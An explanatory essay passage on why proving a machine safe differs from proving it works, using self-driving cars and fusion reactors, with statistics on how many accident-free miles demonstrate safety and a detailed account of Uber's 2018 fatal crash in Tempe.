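# Why safety is a different problem from functionality when engineering systems like self-driving cars and fusion reactors

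## What does it take to show that a machine works, and what to show that it is safe?

In engineering, functionality is a machine's ability to do the task it was built for, under at least some conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the machine does that task. A self-driving car that crosses a city with nobody at the wheel has proved that it can drive, and a laser experiment that releases more fusion energy than the lasers delivered has proved that such a gain is possible. Neither result shows how often the machine would hurt someone over years of ordinary use. The two technologies are useful to compare because self-driving cars have a large operating record and fusion reactors have almost none. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts that company's driverless mileage alone above 200 million, while nobody has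 yet run a fusion power plant.

The claim that a machine works differs in logical form from the claim that it is safe. "This car can drive itself from the airport to the hotel" is a claim about what is possible, and one successful trip proves it, even if the car failed on its first fifty attempts. "This car almost never kills anyone" is a claim about a rate. It covers every trip the car and its copies will ever make, including trips in weather, traffic and states of repair that no tester has encountered. One safe trip can't prove it, and one fatal trip doesn't strictly refute it, since "almost never" allows for an occasional death. We can learn much about whether it is true only from a large number of trips or from some other kind of evidence.

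### A 10,000-mile demonstration

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND, gives a baseline for human driving of 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one per 92 million miles. The rate for 2025 is nearly the same, at an estimated 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

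A self-driving car a hundred times deadlier than that would still average about 900,000 miles between deaths, so it would very likely complete a 10,000-mile demonstration without killing anyone. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. With *F* at 1.09 in a million and *n* at 10,000, this comes to 0.989, or about 99%.

A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would complete the 10,000 miles without a death about 9,999 times in 10,000. Either car is likely to complete them without a death, so doing so is almost no evidence of which car it is. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then watched a car drive all 10,000 miles without a death, should lower the probability that it was the deadly one from 50% to 49.7%.

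Early test programmes drove far too few miles to give a convincing count of deaths. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none fatal. The cars almost always had trained operators on board, ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison with human drivers that was inconclusive about injuries and deaths because the cars had not driven enough miles. By the arithmetic above, even the hundred-times-deadlier car would get through 1.3 million miles without a death about one time in four.

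This arithmetic overstates what the demonstration shows, because it treats each test mile as a fair sample of ordinary driving. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, adds the condition that the test cars must drive under the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Ten thousand miles on dry roads in daylight, along a route that the makers picked, fall well short of this. After such a demonstration, we know little more than we did before about how the car behaves on an icy road at night.

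### The vocabulary, with a kettle

An electric kettle illustrates most of the terms. Its functionality is its ability to boil water, which anyone can check in three minutes. Its reliability is the probability that it will keep doing this for a given time, such as every morning for three years. Its safety depends on whether the risk of a scald, a shock or a fire is low enough to accept, whether or not the kettle works.

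A hazard is a state of the machine that can lead to harm when circumstances are unfavourable. A full, hot kettle with its cord hanging over the edge of the worktop is in such a state, even though it harms no one until, say, a toddler pulls the cord. A failure mode is a particular way a machine can go wrong. For example, the switch that should cut the kettle's power at boiling point may stick, or the lid may crack and drip.

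The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of operation over which failures are counted. If the switch sticks once in 10,000 boils on average, exposure is measured in boils and the failure rate is one per 10,000. The choice of unit matters. An office kettle that boils 20 times each working day boils about 15,000 times in three years, while a kettle in a holiday cottage that boils 20 times a year boils only 60 times. Both owners may report three years without a stuck switch, but only the office's report is much evidence that the switch rarely sticks. Engineers usually count miles for cars, and may count hours or plasma pulses for fusion machines.

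Kalra and Paddock calculate reliability by subtracting the failure rate from one. A rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is therefore a reliability of 99.9999989% per mile. This very high figure is the average for American drivers, including drunk drivers.

Risk combines how often failures happen with how bad they are. The simplest way to calculate it is to multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it does and add up the results. Kalra and Paddock report that human drivers have 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose an automated fleet had 95 crashes and 2.18 deaths over the same distance. Its operator could truthfully announce that it crashed half as often as human drivers, even though it killed people at twice the rate. Human drivers also have about 170 times as many reported crashes as deaths, so evidence about crash rates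 arrives long before evidence about death rates.

### Automated driving

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the best-known example. Its driverless taxi service had reached 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

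The car first has to sense what is around it. Waymo says it combines three kinds of sensor. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses and times their return, which gives a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings by day or night. Cameras pick up what lidar can't, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The computer matches this data with a detailed map the company made beforehand, which lets it determine the car's exact position and focus its processing on whatever is new, like a temporary stop sign.

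The software predicts several possible paths for each nearby road user, because a cyclist ahead will be somewhere else in two seconds, and then chooses a path, speed and lane for the car. Learned models do most of this work, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast model fuses the sensor data for immediate reactions, and a slower one, which draws on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the fast model may detect no obstruction, while the slower one can prompt the car to turn round. A separate layer of software checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

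Driver assistance is a different arrangement, even when the car appears to be doing the same thing. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, sets out the standard scale, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human constantly watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask the human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within limited areas or conditions, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere. The levels describe who has which role, not how well they perform it, so a car that drives badly can still be Level 4.

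Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, despite its name. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the driver remains responsible throughout. The 95% figure is impressive as a measure of functionality, but it is much weaker evidence of what the software would do alone, because a human was there to catch its mistakes. The crash record therefore reflects both the software and the driver. Waymo similarly calls the step-by-step improvement of driver assistance a "false summit" and insists on miles without a human in the car. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that this position is convenient for the company with the most such miles, but Waymo still seems right about the evidence.

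Every driverless service so far also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. In October 2026 UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* described robotaxi service zones that covered only parts of six metropolitan areas, with cars that kept mainly to low-speed routes and mostly avoided highways. The fleet had driven nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision, but because those miles were mostly on slow streets, they provide little evidence of how the same car would handle a highway merge.

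### Fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most fusion projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction makes a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). The neutron carries about four fifths of the energy. It has no electric charge, so magnets can't hold it, and a power plant would have to catch its energy as heat in the surrounding walls. The helium nucleus is charged, so it can stay in the fuel and help keep it hot.

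The fuel has to be extremely hot, because nuclei repel one another and only fast ones get close enough to fuse. At such temperatures electrons come loose from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a deuterium-tritium plasma below about 50 million degrees Celsius radiates away more energy than the helium nuclei produced by fusion can put back, even if it loses no heat in any other way. The plasma must also be dense enough, and keep its heat for long enough, for many nuclei to fuse. Designers can trade density against time, and the two leading approaches do so in opposite directions.

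A tokamak holds a thin plasma for a comparatively long time. It is a ring-shaped vacuum chamber surrounded by magnet coils, and its magnetic field keeps the charged particles circling inside the ring and away from the wall. The coils' field alone would let the plasma drift outwards, so the machine also drives a large current through the plasma, which twists the field and cancels the drift. The drawback of this current is that in a disruption, when the machine suddenly loses the plasma, the plasma's heat and current go into the structure within milliseconds. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) records that the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, released 69 megajoules in one experiment in 2023.

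Laser fusion crushes a tiny capsule of fuel to enormous density so that the fuel burns before it flies apart. The main machine for this is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to R&D World, a 2021 experiment there used lasers in a building the size of three football fields to heat a target the size of a BB pellet, producing a hot spot as wide as a human hair and a burst of fusion power that lasted 100 trillionths of a second.

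Researchers compare such machines by their fusion gain, *Q*, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. For laser fusion, the energy put in is counted as the laser energy that reaches the target. The experiment in England that released 69 megajoules had a gain of 0.37, because heating the plasma took more energy than fusion released. NIF's record experiment of April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) gives its gain as 4.13.

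*Q* omits the power used by a plant's magnets, cryogenics and cooling systems, among other things, and doesn't measure how long the high gain lasts or how stable the plasma is, according to *Talking about Q greater than 1*, a page from Proxima Fusion, which develops fusion plants. A plant also loses a lot of energy when it converts electricity into the form that drives fusion, and again when it converts the fusion energy back into electricity. If a laser turned 10% of its electricity into light and the plant turned 40% of the fusion energy back into electricity, a gain of 4.13 would return about a sixth of the electricity the laser used. Because of these losses, Wurzel and Hsu think a practical plant likely needs a gain of at least 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) uses a stricter ratio,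 the plant's total electrical output divided by the power it takes to run the plant, and puts the usual requirement at 10 or more.

A record gain shows what the machine can do. NIF first passed a gain of one in December 2022, and that single experiment was enough to show that it was possible. The April 2025 record came from a repeat test of a target design that had earlier yielded about 5 megajoules. Both tests succeeded, but the second yielded some 70% more energy, which the laboratory attributes to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light.

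## Is a safe machine simply one that works well?

A car that runs someone over isn't working, in the ordinary sense of the word. On this view, safety is part of what it means for a car to work, and engineers who keep improving how it drives will end up with a safe car.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, though it concerns artificial intelligence. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) held that matching a system's goals to human ones is part of building it, just as containment is part of fusion research. He has also said that civil engineers have no special branch for bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, he called it a conceptual trap to take a system as given and then look for ways to make it safe, as if it were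 an alien spaceship that had already landed. He wants engineers to build systems that are safe by construction.

As advice about design, this seems mostly right. Safety features that engineers add late can even cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed there as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

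Russell's view also fits perception in self-driving cars. A car that recognises pedestrians sooner hits fewer of them, and it gives passengers a smoother ride because it can brake earlier and more gently, and brakes less often for things that aren't there. After one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company told investigators that its newer software would have identified her correctly. Uber said this software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

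The fusion comparison is weaker than it looks, because "containment" has two meanings. For fusion researchers, it means holding the plasma in place, which they usually call confinement. This is a matter of functionality, since a plasma that escapes cools down and stops fusing. For nuclear safety engineers, it means keeping radioactive material inside the plant. A machine could hold its plasma perfectly and set a record for fusion gain while radioactive tritium leaked from a pipe. Researchers have to confine the plasma to get any significant fusion, but they could put off containing the radioactive material for years and still publish excellent results.

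A bridge can also work without being safe. Anyone can see that a bridge is standing today, but the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis stood for almost 40 years before it collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people.

### Reliable and unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has spent much of her career arguing against a view similar to Russell's, that a system will be safe if all its parts are reliable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats reliability and safety as different properties, neither of which guarantees the other. Her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) had already compared reliability engineering and system safety as separate approaches. Roughly, reliability engineers try to stop parts from failing, while system safety engineers start from the harm and work back to whatever could cause it, including parts that haven't failed.

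Her standard example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared during its descent to Mars in December 1999. It sent no data on the way down, so investigators could only establish the most probable cause. The lander unfolded its legs while still high above the ground, and the jolt made sensors in the legs produce a brief signal like the one for touchdown. The software stored this signal, and when it began to use the touchdown data at a height of about 40 metres, it found the signal and shut off the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at roughly 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

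The spacecraft was lost although nothing had broken. Its sensors normally gave a brief false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, and the software responded to touchdown signals by shutting off the engines, as required. The written requirements didn't cover the false signal, so the programmers didn't write code to handle it. More reliable legs or code that followed the requirements more closely would not have saved the spacecraft.

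Someone on Russell's side can fairly reply that Mars Polar Lander didn't work either. Nobody was on board, and NASA's loss was the mission itself. The example therefore shows that a system can be unsafe even if each part meets its specification, but not that it can be unsafe when the whole system works. Showing that would take a machine that does what its owner wants and does harm along the way, such as a taxi that is always on time because it passes cyclists with 20 centimetres to spare. Dulac and colleagues note that employees, too, may compromise safety while doing their jobs very reliably in pursuit of goals such as production.

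In a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions, since a machine may be very good at pursuing a goal that people should never have given it. He and Leveson therefore agree that the problem is often what people asked for. Russell's remedy is to include everything we care about in what we ask the machine to do, so that a machine that does harm has, by definition, failed at its job.

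A machine can also be safe but useless, like a kettle that can't scald anyone because it has no plug. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine (2020) that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid a moving object, such as a plastic bag in the wind. Dulac and colleagues point out that if NASA put safety first, it would never launch a spacecraft. Anyone who wants a machine to do something has to decide how much risk to accept, and making the machine better at its task doesn't settle that.

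### The crash in Tempe

Uber's fatal crash is a good test of the two views because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it to the tenth of a second. The account below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along a test route at about 45 miles per hour, with one operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software then kept reclassifying her.

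| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
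| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but without that history the software never correctly predicted her path. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's own operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

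This part of the evidence supports Russell. The car had plenty of time to stop. Under Uber's limits for ordinary braking (at most 7 metres per second squared, building up over 1.4 seconds), it needed about 40 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour. Better perception would have improved both the car's driving and its safety.

The last 1.2 seconds are harder to blame on perception, because by then the software had recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, which the company called action suppression. The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the danger was real and look for a way round, or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

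Uber's reason was that it feared false alarms, which could make the car manoeuvre violently to avoid hazards that didn't exist. The fear was reasonable. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 10,000 miles, and its software detects 99% of them but also raises a false alarm every 100 miles. Over 10,000 miles it would brake hard about 101 times, and about 100 of those stops would be needless. Passengers would hate it, and some of the needless stops would be dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. It's unclear from these figures how many of the 25 followed a needless stop, but they suggest that sudden braking carries some risk.

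So the delay made the car drive better on nearly every trip, and perhaps more safely on some, but it used up a second in a real emergency. At 43 miles per hour, a car travels about 19 metres in that time.

The next part of the design is harder to defend. Once the second was up, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe it was too late to prevent the collision. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before, and the car was going 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. The one-second check for a false alarm was already over, so fear of false alarms can't explain why the car didn't brake as hard as it could.

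The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had both switch off whenever its software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible. The radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Each system could work on its own, but combining them created a hazard, much as in Leveson's account of the lander.

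Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. Emergency braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact, hardly earlier than when Uber's software detected the emergency. Yet the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles per hour. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, so 17 is probably an overestimate. Even so, the result suggests that braking at once would have helped a great deal.

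The remaining safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Investigators found no mechanical defect in the car, and the driving system reported no fault during the trip.

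### Somewhere safe to stop

If a kettle malfunctions, you can switch it off, which leaves only a jug of hot water. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a condition that a machine can enter and stay in without serious risk of harm. A machine that can always reach a safe state quickly is much easier to make safe than one that can't, because its designers don't need to foresee everything that might go wrong. They only need to ensure that problems are detected and the machine stops. Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about ships, which carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed every possible cause of sinking.

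A separate shutdown system also makes the risk of harm easier to estimate. Suppose a machine develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours, and its shutdown system fails to respond once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, harm follows about once in 10 million hours. Engineers would struggle to test the machine for that long, but they can trigger the shutdown a few thousand times and count how often it fails.

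A car at speed cannot reach a safe state immediately. At 70 miles per hour on a motorway, a car braking within Uber's ordinary limits would take about 90 metres to stop, and it would have to keep steering and monitoring the road throughout. If the monitoring has failed, the car may not detect that it should stop. Once stopped, it may be in a live lane with a lorry behind it. SAE International calls this stopped state a "minimal risk condition", which is a sensible term because some risk remains. Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it together, as Waymo's did during a power cut.

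A fusion plasma goes out by itself unless it stays at tens of millions of degrees and receives a steady supply of fuel, and almost any fault interferes with one or the other. If the magnets stop confining the plasma, it touches the wall and cools. If the fuel supply stops, the fuel left in a tokamak's chamber lasts only seconds. The core of a fission reactor, by contrast, usually holds enough fuel for a year or more, and it sustains a chain reaction in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Even after the operators stop the chain reaction, radioactive decay keeps heating the core, at first with around 6% of the reactor's full power, so they must keep cooling it for days.

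Jassby (2017), in *Fusion reactors*, an article critical of fusion power, reports advocates' claim that a fusion reactor could never have the runaway chain reaction that leads to a meltdown. They are right about the physics, because the neutrons from one fusion reaction don't set off the next. But losing the plasma doesn't make the plant safe. Tritium remains in the pipes and radioactivity in the walls, and a sudden loss of plasma can damage the machine.

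Whether people can use a safe state also depends on what they need the machine for. Dulac and colleagues observe that an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel its flights in bad weather with little consequence, whereas in wartime it may have to fly them to carry out its mission. Similarly, operators can shut down a power station that supplies a hospital, but they will have reasons not to, especially when they only suspect a fault.

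### One design, two kinds of evidence

Russell's objection is right about much of the design work. The same engineers, working on the same sensors and software, can often make a car both functional and safe, and a company that leaves safety to a separate team at the end will probably do it badly. We could even call safety a function, so that the car's job is to reach the hotel and to kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. But an engineer can check the first requirement in an afternoon, and the second would still take much longer.

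Engineers still need evidence that a system is safe, even when they build it to be safe by construction. Russell suggested in his talk that engineers who do their job right won't have to do any testing, but someone still has to find out whether they did it right. Any proof that a design is safe also rests on assumptions about the world, and a proof that assumed pedestrians use crosswalks would not have protected Herzberg.

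Uber's claim about its newer software has the same limitation. If the new version brakes four seconds before impact when engineers run it on the data from Tempe, that is good evidence it can handle a woman pushing a bicycle across that road on that night, but the engineers knew about this case when they wrote the software. To show that the new version was safe, Uber would also have needed to measure how often it misses people in situations nobody had thought to replay, and how often it brakes hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

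## How many accident-free miles would prove a self-driving car safe?

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. We learn almost nothing about how deadly a car is from 10,000 miles without a death, and little more from 1.3 million.

### The rule of three

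If *F* is again the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A car exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and a 5% chance of driving 275 million.

A tester can therefore choose a distance that such a car would rarely complete without a death. If the test cars complete it anyway, either they are safer than that or they were lucky. The confidence level *C* is one minus the chance of that much luck:

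*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ

To find the distance for a given confidence level, rewrite this as *R*ⁿ = 1 − *C* and take logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* ln(*R*) = ln(1 − *C*). So:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

When *F* is tiny, ln(*R*) is almost exactly −*F*. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − *C*) is ln(0.05), or about −3. The required distance is therefore about 3/*F*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If *F* is 1.09 per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

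The rule works for anything we can count. If an office kettle boils 15,000 times and its switch never sticks, we can be 95% confident that the switch sticks less than once in 5,000 boils.

"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It's easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the car is safe. Suppose 1,000 companies test cars that are all very slightly deadlier than human drivers. About 50 will complete 275 million miles without a death, and all 50 will be wrong to conclude that their cars are as safe as a human driver.

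The 95% confidence level is a convention. By the same formula, 99% confidence requires about 420 million miles and 50% confidence about 64 million. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. For a whole car this would be a weak test, since a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass it half the time.

However, most cars that are only modestly safer than human drivers would fail the 95% test. A car twice as safe would still kill someone within 275 million miles, and so fail, about 78% of the time. A car ten times as safe would fail about 26% of the time.

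### When someone dies during the test

One death doesn't show that the car is worse than human drivers, who average one every 92 million miles. But the tester can no longer use the zero-failure formula, and has to calculate the chance that a car with the human death rate would finish the test with at most one death. If *m* is the expected number of deaths at that rate, the chance of no deaths is e⁻ᵐ and the chance of exactly one is *m*e⁻ᵐ. The sum falls to 5% when *m* is 4.74, which takes 435 million miles. So the first death adds 160 million miles, or about seven more years for the fleet of 100 cars. A second death would raise the total to nearly 580 million miles.

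Zhao and colleagues consider a company that blames the first death involving its cars on bad luck and asks to continue testing. The more miles the cars had driven without a death, the more they usually have to drive to support the company's earlier safety claim again. By the formula above, the extra distance is 58% of the original distance, so a company with a billion miles before the death would need about 580 million more.

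A car exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing the original test. Letting the company extend the test after one death raises the car's overall chance of passing to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again. To keep that chance at 5%, a regulator has to set the rules, including a longer distance, before the test begins.

### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

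The zero-failure test gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure the rate itself to within 20%, assuming it is about the same as the human rate.

A count of random events typically varies by about its own square root. If we expect 96 deaths, chance alone will often move the count by about 10, or roughly 10%. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far on either side, so 96 deaths are just enough to measure the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many deaths and miles.

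The third calculation comes closest to answering what most people want to know, whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose the cars really are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they are safer at all, the fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the automated cars about 99, a difference large enough to distinguish from chance variation most of the time. Over 5 billion miles, the expected deaths would be 54 and 43, and the test would fail to detect the improvement half the time.

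| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, that the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show that a car 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

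Kalra and Paddock add that the better the cars get, the harder it becomes to assess them accurately. This is true of measuring a car's fatality rate. Measuring it to within 20% requires 96 deaths, and a car ten times as safe as human drivers would have to drive 88 billion miles before that many occurred. But showing that a car is safer than human drivers is easier when the improvement is large. The third calculation gives 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement and roughly 1.1 billion for a car twice as safe. It becomes hard again when a company wants to show that a new version is safer than an already very safe old one, because there are almost no deaths to compare.

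All these figures treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, which makes them too low. Kalra and Paddock point out that the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to the 1.09 they used for 2013. It was 1.26 in 2023 and an estimated 1.20 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.02 for that half-year. The zero-failure test would take about 238 million miles against the 2023 rate and 294 million against the 2026 rate. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that companies may also pick whichever benchmark makes them look best. For example, a company could compare its driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

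### Counting crashes instead

The mileage required is inversely proportional to the rate of the event, so common events need far fewer miles. Human drivers have about 70 times as many reported injuries as deaths, so the distances in the injury column are about 70 times shorter than those for deaths. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. That distance is longer than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, but shorter than every figure for deaths.

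In 2016, on the mailing list where Thomas had written, Peter Bishop, chief scientist of the safety consultancy Adelard, suggested more or less that testers should count crashes rather than deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will keep stopping crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. He read off Kalra and Paddock's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or one year for 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

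The 65 million miles in the table are a more realistic requirement than one million. About a million miles would be enough for a fleet that had no crashes at all, but that is unlikely, if only because other drivers will hit its cars. Google's early cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, although seven were too minor to require a report to the motor vehicle department.

Even then, the result would only be about crashes. To draw a conclusion about deaths, we would have to assume that an automated car's crashes are as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. Bishop's point about seat belts makes this plausible for the people inside the car, but seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians.

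A car's safety monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that if the records give only the total for both kinds of failure, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be cautious.

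### Software that may fail once in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before carmakers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that equipment in civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. By comparison, a car traveling at 25 miles per hour and matching human drivers' death rate would kill someone about once every 3.7 million hours.

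If a system fails once every billion hours on average, one copy running continuously would take about 114,000 years to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after about 11 years on average.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait an average of more than a million years for a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli doubted that testers could often afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

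One failure also isn't enough to judge a system by. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a tester who wants to distinguish a system that meets their target from one that fails ten times as often. If the tester stops at the first failure and is willing to reject a good system only 5% of the time, the tester has to accept any system that runs for about 513 million hours, across all copies, before failing. The bad system lasts that long about 60% of the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting the bad system to about 1%, but takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies running.

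Even if programmers fix bugs during the test and project the improvement forward, reaching the target can still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six successive versions. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in tests of a military-style command and control system. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

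Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could reach the same target in about 16 months if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. An emergency shutdown system may come close to this, whereas a flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

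### An even chance of as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked a more practical question. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, what is the chance that it will run another *t* hours without failing?

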